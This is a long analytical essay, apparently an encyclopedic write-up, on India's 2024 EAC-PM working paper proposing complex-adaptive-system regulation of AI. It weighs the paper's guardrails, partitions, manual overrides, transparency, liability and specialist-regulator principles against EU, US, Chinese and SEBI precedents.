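# India's 2024 EAC-PM paper on regulating AI as a complex adaptive system

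## The paper, its authors and its main ideas

*A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sanjeev Sanyal, Pranav Sharma and Chirag Dudani, is working paper EAC-PM/WP/26/2024 of the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister of India (EAC-PM). The authors argue that artificial intelligence (AI) behaves like a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts keep adjusting to one another, and that nobody can predict its course. They conclude that governments should not rely on sorting AI systems by risk in advance, as the European Union does. They propose that regulators instead set some hard limits, ensure that people can intervene, decide beforehand who is accountable for damage, and change the rules as they learn. They take their model from the stock market, where regulators keep order without knowing which way prices will move.

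The authors wrote the paper in late 2023, when governments were choosing between different ways of handling AI. The United States had obtained voluntary commitments from the leading companies, China required developers to register their algorithms with the state, and the EU was finishing its AI Act. India had no AI law. Sanyal and his co-authors criticized all the foreign models and proposed their own.

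### Who wrote it, and with what authority

Sanyal is a member of the council. Dudani was an assistant consultant there, and Sharma was a consultant on science diplomacy at the Indian National Science Academy. According to the EAC-PM's *About Us* page, the council is an independent body that advises the government, particularly the prime minister. It analyses any issue the prime minister refers to it, "economic or otherwise", and can take up questions of macroeconomic importance on its own initiative. Its terms of reference give it no power to make or enforce rules. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy.

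The paper has modest standing even as advice. Its authors take sole responsibility for its contents, and according to a disclaimer on the second page, neither the EAC-PM nor the Government of India endorses the accuracy of its facts, figures or opinions.

Some coverage missed this distinction. Money9's *PM advisors urge comprehensive control and strictest regulation for AI* (2024) presented the proposals as the council's own. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Complex Adaptive System Framework for AI Regulation* (2024), an entry in a database of digital policy measures, lists the paper as an action by India's central government, although it was a proposal by three people that nobody had adopted.

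In the acknowledgements, the authors thank the council's then chairman, Bibek Debroy, along with several academics and Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal. Matthan later reviewed the paper in *CAS Regulations for AI*, a column in the newspaper Mint. He called the approach novel and refreshing but objected to four of its five principles.

### From a newspaper column to a working paper

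Sanyal and Dudani (2023) published an early version of the argument, *How Best To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, in the Hindustan Times on 7 November 2023. The column already drew the comparison with markets and proposed partitions, transparency, control points and accountability. Some of its wording reappears in the paper, slightly softened. Regulatory approaches built on assessing risk in advance "are unlikely to work" in the column and "seem unlikely to be sustained" in the paper. Several of the paper's footnotes have access dates of 6 and 8 November 2023, which suggests that the paper was under way when the column ran.

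Sanyal argued publicly for AI regulation again on 23 November. He wanted a regulator like Sebi, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which oversees the country's stock markets, according to the Press Trust of India report *Need Sebi-like regulatory model for artificial intelligence* in Business Standard. He also asked for regular audits, manual overrides like a stock exchange's circuit breakers, and accountability established before anything goes wrong. Asked how soon such regulation might come, he said it would happen "reasonably fast".

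The paper's release date is uncertain. The cover gives only "January 2024", and the EAC-PM's web page for the paper has no date. Digital Policy Alert gives 30 January 2024, and Money9 ran its story the next day, citing The Economic Times. But Insights on India's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 12 December 2023 page for civil-service exam candidates, already describes the paper as released, with the same title and five principles. That date is believable because the page's other news item is the EU's provisional deal on the AI Act, which was then a few days old.

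Most likely, a version circulated in early December and the numbered edition drew wider notice at the end of January. The numbered edition mentions the EU deal of December 2023, so the authors finished it after that. January 2024 is the safest date to cite.

### Indian policy at that moment

In 2023 the Indian government gave several answers on whether it would regulate AI. On 9 March, in Bengaluru, MeitY presented *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), a set of slides for a law to succeed the Information Technology Act of 2000. The slides included the "definition and regulation of hi-risk AI systems", with a framework for testing their quality. In April the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, seemed to contradict this in a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. He wrote that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence",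 according to Deccan Herald.

In May, Vaishnaw's deputy, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, tried to hold both positions. "We will not regulate AI, but we will establish safeguards," he said, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable innovation* (2023). He said the safeguards would be part of the planned Digital India Act. By August, *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), a Press Trust of India commentary in Udayavani, described a position that had swung between extremes.

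The last official statement before the paper was the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), another reply to Parliament, dated 6 December. It promised no AI law. Chandrasekhar, answering for the ministry, spoke of a framework for growth and innovation with "guardrails for ethical & safe use", and pointed to the existing IT Act and a newly passed data protection act.

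Sanyal and his co-authors wanted more regulation than the IT ministry (MeitY) did, and a different kind. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India drawing on seventeen interviews, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) found that MeitY favoured a "light touch" and that senior officials, including the IT minister, supported risk-based rules. The two researchers cite the EAC-PM paper as a sign that some factions in government wanted to go further.

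Other parts of the proposal had Indian precedents. Insights on India notes that the telecom regulator had suggested a statutory AI authority in July 2023, though with a risk-based framework. The slides in *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* call for an "evolvable" law with rules that officials can update. MeitY was thus proposing to combine adaptable rules and special treatment for high-risk AI in a single law, whereas the EAC-PM paper sets them against each other.

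### Complex adaptive systems and two kinds of rule

City traffic is an everyday example of a complex adaptive system. Each driver picks a route and changes it in response to what other drivers do, and together they create jams that no driver chose. If the city widens a road, drivers switch to it, and it may end up as full as before. Someone who studied a single driver closely would learn little about where tomorrow's jam will be.

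Specialists call patterns like this emergent because they arise from interaction between the parts and cannot be inferred from the parts alone. They call a system nonlinear when effects are out of proportion to causes, as when one stalled car holds up traffic across half a district. Sanyal and colleagues use both terms and give ant colonies, brains and cities as examples.

The paper varies in how firmly it applies the concept to AI. In the summary, AI systems are "akin to" complex adaptive systems. In the introduction, AI "constitutes" one, but in the next sentence AI systems only "combine elements" of one. The difference matters because if AI only resembles such a system in some respects, a regulator still has to ask whether those respects are the ones that prevent prediction.

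Ex-ante risk classification means assigning AI systems to risk levels before any harm occurs and attaching duties to each level. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which has four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems face heavy obligations, such as documentation, human oversight and an assessment before they reach the market.

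Under adaptive regulation, a regulator revises rules as monitoring shows how the regulated thing behaves. The idea is not unique to India. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) similarly contrasts adaptive governance with a traditional kind marked by slow legislation and top-down implementation. Reviewers for Engineering X, an initiative of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, also recommend adaptive regulation for complex systems, because people navigate such systems rather than control them. But they add that it requires "strengthened anticipation". Sanyal and his co-authors hope to manage with very little anticipation, though a regulator can adapt its rules without giving up on forecasts.

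Under risk classification, a bank or a regulator assesses the intended use of a chatbot that answers customers' questions before launch and assigns it a risk level. This would probably be the limited level, where the main duty is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. If the bank later lets the chatbot approve refunds, or many customers begin to follow its investment advice, the duties stay the same until somebody notices and reclassifies it.

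Under the EAC-PM paper's scheme, the chatbot's starting risk level matters much less. From the first day, the chatbot can answer questions but not move money, it runs separately from the payment system, and bank staff can shut it off. The bank reports failures to a regulator, who monitors how people actually use the chatbot and tightens or loosens the limits. The drawback is that a harmless chatbot must also meet some of these requirements, because Sanyal and colleagues want the barriers between systems to apply whatever the perceived risk.

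### Five principles, and a phrase that is not among them

The authors reduce their scheme to five principles:

1. Guardrails and partitions: regulators set fixed limits on what an AI system may do, and barriers between systems keep a failure in one from spreading to others, as firebreaks do in a forest.
2. Manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints: people keep the means to halt or redirect an AI system, and a high-risk action needs the consent of several authorised people.
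3. Transparency and explainability: developers open their core algorithms to outside auditors and publish factsheets on how they built each system and where its known limits lie.
4. Distinct accountability: the law settles in advance who is liable for a malfunction, so that developers and operators have "skin in the game", and they must report incidents in a standard form.
5. A specialist regulator: one expert body with a broad mandate monitors AI systems, keeps a national registry of algorithms and adjusts the rules quickly.

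The second principle is the paper's closest equivalent to the "kill switch" that commentators on AI policy now often discuss. The authors use the terms "manual overrides" and "circuit breakers" rather than "kill switch". Circuit breakers are the rules by which a stock exchange halts trading when an index moves by a set amount. Sanyal was still using these terms in July 2025, when he proposed "manual override circuit breakers", according to Business Today's *'SEBI for AI'* (2025).

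The origin of the shorthand is uncertain. The closest match is a reader's essay published by ThePrint in 2025, *Taming the Machine*, with a section headed "Circuit Breakers & Kill Switches". The essayist makes the same comparison with stock markets, raises much the same objections to the American, European and Chinese models and calls for an "AI SEBI", but mentions neither Sanyal nor the paper. The phrase may equally have come from general usage. Hall reported in Scientific American in September 2026, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that it was common in policy debate but had no settled meaning.

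Two months later Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, in *AI Kill Switches*, described kill switches as systems that let an organisation rapidly shut down processes believed to be contributing to an ongoing harmful event. The Indian authors' manual overrides are broader, because they can redirect a system as well as halt it. The authors also want overrides at several points in the chain of processing, so calling them a "kill switch" would wrongly suggest a single button. A circuit breaker differs from both because it trips automatically at a threshold and trading resumes afterwards.

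Sanyal and colleagues' stated aim is also more limited than their warnings about "runaway AI" might suggest. They say they are not trying to forecast AI's development over decades or to regulate it in detail along the way. They want "ethical guardrails today for foreseeable risks", ways to adapt those guardrails as needed, and enough human oversight throughout a system's life. This aim fits poorly with their conclusion, where they call themselves "agnostic to risk assessment", because setting guardrails for foreseeable risks requires assessing those risks. They make such an assessment themselves when they give decisions about nuclear weapons as an example of a territory that AI must not enter.

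## The argument that AI is too unpredictable for rules based on risk classes

Sanyal and colleagues never set out their argument step by step, but it amounts to four claims:

1. AI is a complex adaptive system, or resembles one.
2. Nobody can predict the course of such a system.
3. Risk classes that a regulator fixes in advance will therefore fail.
4. Regulators should therefore set boundaries and adapt their rules as they learn.

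The third claim follows from the first two only if the thing that behaves unpredictably is also the thing that the regulator classifies. The argument therefore depends heavily on what "AI" refers to in the first claim.

### What the complex system is

The paper seems to use "system" in several senses. Sometimes the system is a single program, with algorithms as its interacting parts, and sometimes it is a set of linked programs. The system is the whole industry when the paper compares AI development to evolution, with technical variants competing and spreading.

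Their one worked example concerns two linked programs. A facial-recognition system goes through billions of small adjustments, chosen by a second program called a neural architecture search algorithm. If the search program develops in an unexpected way, the facial-recognition system comes out very different. (Strictly, such a search picks the layout of the network and ordinary training then sets its parameters, but the point survives the correction.)

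This example shows that developers may not know in advance what the search will produce, but a regulator may still be able to assess the result. The search normally ends before anyone installs the system, so an evaluator can test the finished network on many kinds of faces. The EU's AI Act treats biometric identification as a high-risk use, whatever network does the matching. The example would be stronger if the search continued after release, because the system would then keep changing after its assessment.

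The concept of a complex adaptive system fits linked AI systems better than isolated ones. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) write that many products now depend on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies adapt to specific tasks. A defect in one model can therefore affect many products at once. They compare this with power and telecommunications networks, where a power cut can bring down the internet, and that outage can cause further power cuts. They also describe feedback loops. For example, an algorithm that predicts house prices may influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed into its next predictions.

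But Kolt and colleagues say that the danger depends on how connected a system is, and that AI in closed settings probably poses less severe risks. A regulator could use this difference to group systems by risk, so this version of the complexity argument is compatible with risk classes.

Others define the complex system even more broadly. AEI's *The AI Ecosystem Is Complex and Dynamic* includes developers, funders, scientists and the firms that put models into their products. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, also includes users, markets and the regulators' own rules. Paz distinguishes complicated systems, which experts can take apart and predict, from complex ones, whose members react to each other and to attempts at control.

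Paz derives a different objection from this, that companies will design around risk classes. A company might split a product into parts that each fall below a threshold, or shift a risky function to a business partner. Compliance then rises while the harm moves elsewhere. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* gives a possible example. The AI Act uses 10²⁵ training operations as a marker of systemic risk in general-purpose models, and a developer could train several models to just under that figure.

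I find no such argument in the EAC-PM paper, though it would have helped.

This argument depends only on self-interest, but it counts against any rule that sets a boundary, including the limits and partitions that Sanyal and colleagues propose.

### "Unpredictable" and "non-deterministic"

The EAC-PM paper treats "predictable" and "deterministic" as nearly interchangeable. It says that AI does not follow a "predictable and fundamentally deterministic path", and it faults the EU for trying to classify risks in a non-deterministic system. A process is deterministic if its present state fixes the next one, and predictable if someone can work out in advance what it will do. The butterfly effect, which the paper invokes repeatedly, is a property of deterministic systems that makes them hard to predict.

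A short calculation shows the difference. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1−x), so chance plays no part. Starting from 0.2, the sequence runs 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59, 0.97 and so on.

A second run starts at 0.2000001, a gap of 10⁻⁷ from the first. The gap widens at some steps and narrows at others, but on average it doubles with each step. This is because if x = sin²θ, then 4x(1−x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any small error in it. Since 2²³ is about 8.4 million, the gap reaches order one after about 23 steps, and the first run is then no use for predicting the second. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the useful prediction by only about three steps.

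Yet for almost every starting point, the long-run average is 1/2, and the value exceeds 0.9 about a fifth of the time. Someone who needed protection against values above 0.9 could plan for them without predicting when they would come, much as insurers do with house fires.

The rule in the calculation never changes, but developers keep changing how they build AI models, so evidence is needed to establish whether AI has any stable averages.

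### How predictable AI has been

Some aggregate measures of AI have improved fairly steadily. Kolt and colleagues note that a model's loss, the standard measure of its error in training, falls along a smooth curve as developers increase data, computing power and model size. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

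The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth then sped up. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* described the faster pace and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

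Even a good trend can therefore produce a poor forecast. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and doubling every seven months would have raised it to about seven hours by November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours, though the comparison is rough because METR had moved to new and harder tasks.

Particular abilities are much harder to predict. When ARC Prize launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize. Kolt and colleagues give an earlier example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years, but OpenAI's o3 soon solved over a quarter of them, up from 2% for previous models.

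The second claim is too strong about AI in general, but reasonable about specific abilities. How much this matters depends on the rule. A program that screens job applicants can reject people unfairly whether it is simple or advanced, so a regulator can classify that use as risky without forecasting the program's abilities. Fixed classes are harder to justify for a general-purpose model, because people may find uses that depend on abilities nobody expected it to have.

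### The American, British and Chinese models

Sanyal and colleagues reject four foreign approaches, but only their objection to the EU's rests on AI being unpredictable. They fault the United States for relying on unenforceable voluntary commitments. They saw Biden's executive order of October 2023 as a move towards oversight, though still advisory, whereas Kolt and colleagues describe its reporting requirements as binding. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He later issued an order seeking to pre-empt the states' AI laws in the name of competitiveness, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recounts. Sanyal and colleagues' worry about unenforceable rules looks well founded, since a change of president was enough to remove the main federal rules.

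The paper's complaint about Britain is similar. The British government issued principles without legal force and left existing regulators to apply them, which the paper describes as a possible pretext for deregulation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, a new government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

The EAC-PM paper is inconsistent on China. It says China is better placed than any other country to regulate complex applications, then warns that closed bureaucratic control without feedback can end in catastrophe. Its evidence for the warning is the "likely lab-leak origin of Covid-19". That origin is disputed, and one of the three sources the paper cites for it is a report in Science about studies pointing to an animal market in Wuhan. Even if the virus did come from a laboratory, that would be weak evidence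 of how well officials can supervise algorithms.

China's AI rules also look more adaptive than the paper suggests. The government issued rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. It called the 2023 rules "interim", and Kolt and colleagues expected a broader AI law, first circulated in draft in March 2024, to replace them.

### Whether the EU's risk classes failed

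The paper objects to the EU's risk classes because a system's risk can change after a regulator has classified it, as in the example of the bank's chatbot. It also argues that nobody agrees on what "high risk" means, but that is a problem of vague drafting, which better definitions might fix.

The best evidence for this argument comes from the drafting of the EU's AI Act, before the paper was published. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Foundation models did not fit its risk levels, because they have no single use, and lawmakers had to add separate provisions partway through. *Adaptive Regulation* says this replaced the law's architecture and argues that it was possible only because the Act was still a draft. Kolt and colleagues find that the final text still largely neglects unexpected effects, because it defines systemic risk in terms of actual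 or "reasonably foreseeable" ones.

Sanyal later went further and called the EU system "bound to fail" because it requires officials to say in advance what is risky. The Mainstream's *Sanjeev Sanyal says AI Regulation System in the EU is bound to fail* gives no date for the interview, but the article appeared after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and apparently by September 2025.

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law moved the date for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

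The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures as the reasons, not unpredictability. According to the preamble, these delays together made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026.

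Politics also played a part. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had wanted to pause the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the talk of competitiveness and lighter burdens around the Omnibus, but considers its changes "more cosmetic than real". Lawmakers also turned down a more adaptive option. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to readiness, but the final law sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

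Two of the amendments concern the classes themselves. One narrows the definition of a "safety component", because the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk. The other bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. For the ban, the preamble cites technological and social developments since the Act's adoption, so the original list missed something. The EU added a fixed limit after seeing how people used the technology, which is close to what Sanyal and colleagues recommend. But the response was slow, as the ban applies from 2 December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force.

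Many critics now emphasise that slowness. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* objects that the Act has plenty of review clauses but lets only the Commission act on them. A study by Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, found that trying to anticipate risks and write comprehensive rules made adaptation difficult.

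The third claim therefore has partial support. Fixed risk classes have failed to cover important developments, and the EU has been slow to revise those classes. But the main high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there is no record of how they work, and their delay came mostly from poor preparation.

### Boundaries are also rules made in advance

Two of the paper's proposals are hard to reconcile with its argument. Predefined liability requires lawmakers to divide responsibility among developers, operators and users before anything goes wrong. Universal partitions require them to decide in advance that links between AI systems are dangerous enough to restrict everywhere, which is a broader judgement about risk than any in the AI Act's high-risk list.

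The paper's claim to be agnostic about risk assessment also conflicts with its section on accountability, which proposes sorting sectors and apps by risk level and using the results to model the wider system. The paper also reserves some safeguards for "high-risk" applications and actions, which somebody has to identify. Its conclusion presents the framework as free of the burden of predicting risk, and therefore of human bias, but deciding what counts as high-risk brings both back.

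A defender of the paper could reply that some advance rules depend much less on forecasts than others. A law that makes operators pay for damage covers accidents that nobody imagined, and a barrier between two systems can contain a failure whatever its cause. But if a dangerous system is put in too low a risk class, its operator has few duties until somebody notices the mistake. On this reading, the paper opposes relying mainly on fixed risk classes but accepts judging risk in general.

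This seems the best defence of the paper, and some other work supports it. Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm can spread through connected systems, delay may multiply the damage, while the cost of early safeguards often grows only in proportion. Regulators then have reason to act before they know exactly what will go wrong. Europe also illustrates the case for settling liability early. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes how incidents involving AI agents have intensified the argument over who should answer for harm since the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

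However, the defence supports adding general protections to risk classes and does not show that regulators can do without the classes. Complexity theory also does not lead specifically to the paper's five instruments. Kolt and colleagues doubt that manual human oversight can work at the scale required and think automated oversight may become necessary. Paz would test policies in simulations before adopting them, and keeps risk assessment as part of a wider analysis.

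A regulator could also make the classes themselves easier to change. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) proposes collecting data on outcomes and setting clear thresholds, such as a number of reported incidents, for adapting the rules. Kolt and colleagues are warier of precise triggers because regulators may need to respond to evidence that nobody listed in advance. With either approach, the chatbot that starts giving investment advice would be reclassified sooner, but the regulator would still need a class to move it into.

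## The five proposed instruments and the stock-market model

Sanyal and colleagues cite the stock market as evidence that an unpredictable system can be regulated. Traders, many of them now computer programs, react to news, prices and each other, and their reactions move the prices that others react to. Nobody can say where a share index will stand next month, yet India and the United States have regulated their markets for decades.

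The paper models its five proposed instruments on stock-market regulation. AI developers would accept audits and publish factsheets, much as companies publish audited accounts. Developers and operators would answer for their systems, as directors answer personally for what their companies do. People would be able to halt an AI the way an exchange halts trading in a crash. Guardrails correspond to limits on how much a trader can bet with borrowed money. Bankruptcy law, which takes a failed company out of its managers' hands, is the "ultimate override". The model for a specialist AI regulator is SEBI, India's securities regulator.

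The EAC-PM paper acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect, since nothing in capital markets resembles an AI system that improves its own design. A more ordinary difference is that a market regulator has something to measure.

### What would trip an AI's circuit breaker

SEBI's *Index based market wide circuit breaker in compulsory rolling settlement* (2001) introduced market-wide circuit breakers in India on 2 July 2001. The National Stock Exchange's web page *Circuit Breakers* sets out the present version, which SEBI revised in 2013. The breakers trip as soon as either of the two main indices, the Sensex or the Nifty 50, rises or falls from the previous day's close by more than a set limit.

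| Move in the index | Time of day | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Before 1 pm | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 1 pm to 2.30 pm | 15 minutes |
| 10% | From 2.30 pm | None |
| 15% | Before 1 pm | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 15% | 1 pm to 2 pm | 45 minutes |
| 15% | From 2 pm | Rest of the day |
| 20% | Any time | Rest of the day |

A halt stops trading in all shares and share derivatives nationwide. If the market reopens the same day, it starts with a 15-minute auction. The exchange recalculates the limits every day. On Friday 13 March 2026 the Nifty closed at 23,151.10, so a move of 2,315.10 points the following Monday would have triggered the first-stage halt.

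The circuit breaker works because the index is a single public number that everyone accepts, and the rule can be applied without knowing why prices moved. Halting trading for 45 minutes is also fairly safe, since shares don't deteriorate in that time.

Few AI systems have such a number. The paper proposes "clear, technically defined thresholds" and automatic alerts when a system crosses one, but gives no examples. If the bank's chatbot from the earlier example could approve refunds, the bank could count refunds per hour and stop the chatbot at three times the usual rate. That would catch a burst of bad refunds, but not slightly bad investment advice to thousands of customers, which may leave no trace for years. A trigger has to measure harm, or something that moves with harm, and somebody has to know beforehand which harm to look for. Circuit breakers therefore suit an AI with one narrow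 job much better than a general-purpose model.

### SEBI's rules for trading algorithms

SEBI has also made rules much closer to the paper's proposals. Its circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (4 February 2025) covers programs that place orders automatically for ordinary investors. These programs need not use AI. A broker must get the exchange's permission for each algorithm and for any change to it. Every order carries an identifier showing which algorithm produced it. The exchange tests the algorithms in simulation, monitors their behaviour, and can use a kill switch on any one algorithm's orders. According to a footnote, the switch is the "last level of defence" and should halt trading automatically when pre-defined conditions occur.

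So India already has a working register of algorithms with an off switch. SEBI also sorts the algorithms in advance. An algorithm is "white box" if users can see and reproduce its logic. Otherwise it is "black box", and its provider must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on it and register it again whenever the logic changes. Exchanges can fast-track simple types, and investors who write their own programs need to register them only above a certain number of orders per second. These classes depend on transparency and speed, which are easier to establish than future harm, but the regulator that the paper takes as its model still fixes them in advance.

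The rules were also slow to take effect. SEBI published a discussion paper on algorithmic trading by retail investors in December 2021 and meant the final rules to apply from August 2025. After brokers and software vendors asked for more time, a later circular (SEBI, 2025) let brokers who were not ready wait until 1 April 2026, more than four years after the discussion paper. SEBI threatened to bar brokers who missed interim deadlines from taking on new retail clients for algorithmic trading.

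### Guardrails and partitions

The authors want regulators to reassess guardrails regularly, and they suggest sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, as financial regulators already allow.

Partitions are the more radical proposal. The paper recommends strict separation between AI systems, however harmless they seem, and between AI and the "Internet of Things" (everyday devices that exchange data online). It also proposes prohibiting a "super-connected" AI and having the state discourage linking everything to everything else.

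Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer whom the authors thank in the paper, thinks this comes too late. In his Mint column he points out that developers build AI out of shared modules and do most of their customising in the upper layers. He accepts that a country could still "air-gap" core systems such as weapons and power grids (physically isolate them from other networks). But engineers would then have to build those systems from scratch and give up much of what others have developed.

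Suppose a grid operator uses an AI to set each power station's output every few minutes. A sensible guardrail would stop the AI from loading a transmission line beyond its rated capacity. A sensible partition would keep it away from the separate equipment that disconnects overloaded lines, so that one fault could not disable both. But the AI also needs readings from thousands of meters and weather stations, which are the kind of connected devices the paper proposes to wall off. A complete partition would cut off those readings. A one-way link that lets readings in but no commands out would keep most of the protection, though false readings could still get through.

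This suggests a partial answer to Matthan, which is that a regulator can restrict a connection without cutting it. SEBI's rules for trading algorithms ban open interfaces between brokers and outside software, and allow access only from a fixed internet address with a key unique to each vendor and client. The modules stay connected, but the broker knows who is using the connection and can close it.

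The paper's technical suggestion is "containerization", which means running each program in a sealed environment. Programmers already do this routinely and cheaply, which is evidence against the claim that partitions are impossible. But it does not solve the problem of shared modules, because two sealed programs that rely on the same foundation model still share its flaws. The paper's summary also calls for partition walls "within deep learning AI models", but the paper never explains how to build one.

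Partitions look practical only if applied selectively, because there is little reason to isolate a program that sorts holiday photographs as strictly as one that runs a power grid.

### Overrides and chokepoints

The paper proposes that engineers place overrides at the points in an AI's processing where a person could most usefully step in. High-risk actions would need consent from enough people that no single failure could let a bad action through. Specially trained reviewers at several levels would check the AI's decisions.

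Matthan objects that people have slower reactions and poorer senses than the machines they would oversee. He adds that one reason for automating decisions was to avoid biased human judgement.

He is right about the grid's fastest decisions. When a large power station fails, the frequency starts to fall within seconds, too quickly for human reviewers to respond. But neither market precedent depends on human reflexes. The circuit breaker trips automatically, and SEBI's kill switch should too. Sanyal and colleagues also allow for automatic safeguards, suggesting that the algorithm itself block some extreme outcomes alongside human intervention. Grid frequency would be a good trigger because it immediately shows whether supply matches demand. If it left a set band around 50 hertz, control could pass automatically from the AI to a simpler program. People would still make the slower decisions,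 such as when to switch the AI back on.

Unlike a stock exchange, a power grid cannot close for the day, because supply has to match demand at every moment. An operator who merely switches off the dispatch software may cause the blackout that the switch was supposed to prevent. An override on a grid therefore needs a simpler program to fall back on and staff who practise using it.

Suppose the AI proposes to cut power to a district, and two engineers must both approve. Each of them wrongly approves 10% of bad proposals. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1% of bad proposals (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), a tenth as many as one engineer would alone.

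If both engineers read the same faulty display, a proposal that looks safe to one will look safe to the other, and the chance that both approve a bad proposal stays near 10%. That chance is the probability that the first engineer approves it multiplied by the probability that the second does given that the first has. With a shared display, the second probability can be close to 1. Even if the engineers' other mistakes are independent, a display that alone makes 8% of bad proposals look safe will still let about 8% through. A second source of data would then help far more than a third engineer, but the paper's advice on redundancy concerns the number of people.

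Joint consent also blocks more good proposals. If each engineer wrongly blocks 5% of them, independently of the other, the pair will block nearly 10%. That error rate is acceptable for cutting off a district, but not for the hundreds of routine adjustments a dispatcher makes in a day.

Unauthorized people can also gain access to an override. In July 2026, people in Delhi were using their phones to stop moving e-rickshaws (three-wheeled electric taxis), though the case did not involve AI. Many e-rickshaws have lithium batteries that owners can monitor over Bluetooth, using phone apps that can also cut the battery's output for maintenance and safety. Prokerala's *How BAT-BMS and similar apps banned by govt can remotely stop e-rickshaws* (2026) explains that some batteries had no password or still had the factory one, so anyone within about 10 to 20 metres could cut their output.

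Only the app, not the ignition key, could restart the vehicle, and one driver paid a mechanic about 300 rupees to switch the battery back on. The Week's *How a battery management app is being used to shut down e-rickshaws* (2026) reports one arrest and says some of the culprits posed as technicians and charged drivers for the repair. Kumar's *Pranks gone rogue* (2026) reports that drivers feared the traffic close behind would hit them. The IT ministry told Google and Apple to remove the apps from their stores.

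The batteries had a manual override that worked as designed, but they lacked a check on who was using it and a way for the driver to reverse it. The paper proposes authentication for approving high-risk actions but says much less about who may press stop. Requiring several people's consent for a shutdown as well would slow the override in a real emergency. A grid operator might do better to let any engineer in the control room stop the AI, allow nobody outside the room to do so, and require two people to restart it.

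### Open algorithms, factsheets and audits

The factsheets would follow a uniform format and include the sources of an AI's training data and measures of its performance. The paper also proposes regular compulsory audits, starting with cybersecurity, and compulsory disclosure of extreme outcomes. Outside auditors would get access to core algorithms through open-source licences.

Matthan replies that transparency often reduces performance. He says AI can read radiology images far more accurately than people, and he would not give up a better chance of detecting a fatal disease just because the algorithm's results cannot be explained. He accepts that explanations may be worth the loss in performance where life and liberty are at stake. This seems inconsistent with his example, since life is surely at stake in a scan for a fatal disease.

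Still, the example shows that people can check a system without being able to explain it. A hospital can compare the AI's readings with later biopsies to learn how often it is wrong, and for which patients. Such an audit doesn't make the AI less accurate. The paper's case is weaker because it asks for audits "of explainability", when audits of results would often be enough.

Open licensing is the weakest part of this proposal, and the market analogy does not support it. A listed company publishes its accounts but not its business plans, and its auditors see the books in confidence. SEBI even tells exchanges to strengthen the confidentiality of retail investors' trading strategies, for instance through non-disclosure agreements and encrypted submissions. Publishing the core algorithm of a modern AI model would also reveal less than the authors suppose, because most of what the model does depends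 on the numbers it acquired in training. An auditor would learn more from a confidential inspection of the trained model.

### Liability and incident reports

Under the proposal, the law would settle liability in advance and require records that let investigators trace a failure to its source. The paper states that the makers of AI tools "will not be let off easily for supposed unintended consequences". In *Potential approach for Artificial Intelligence governance in India*, a lawyer's summary of the proposal, Sandeep G reads this as tying each malfunction to a particular person or department.

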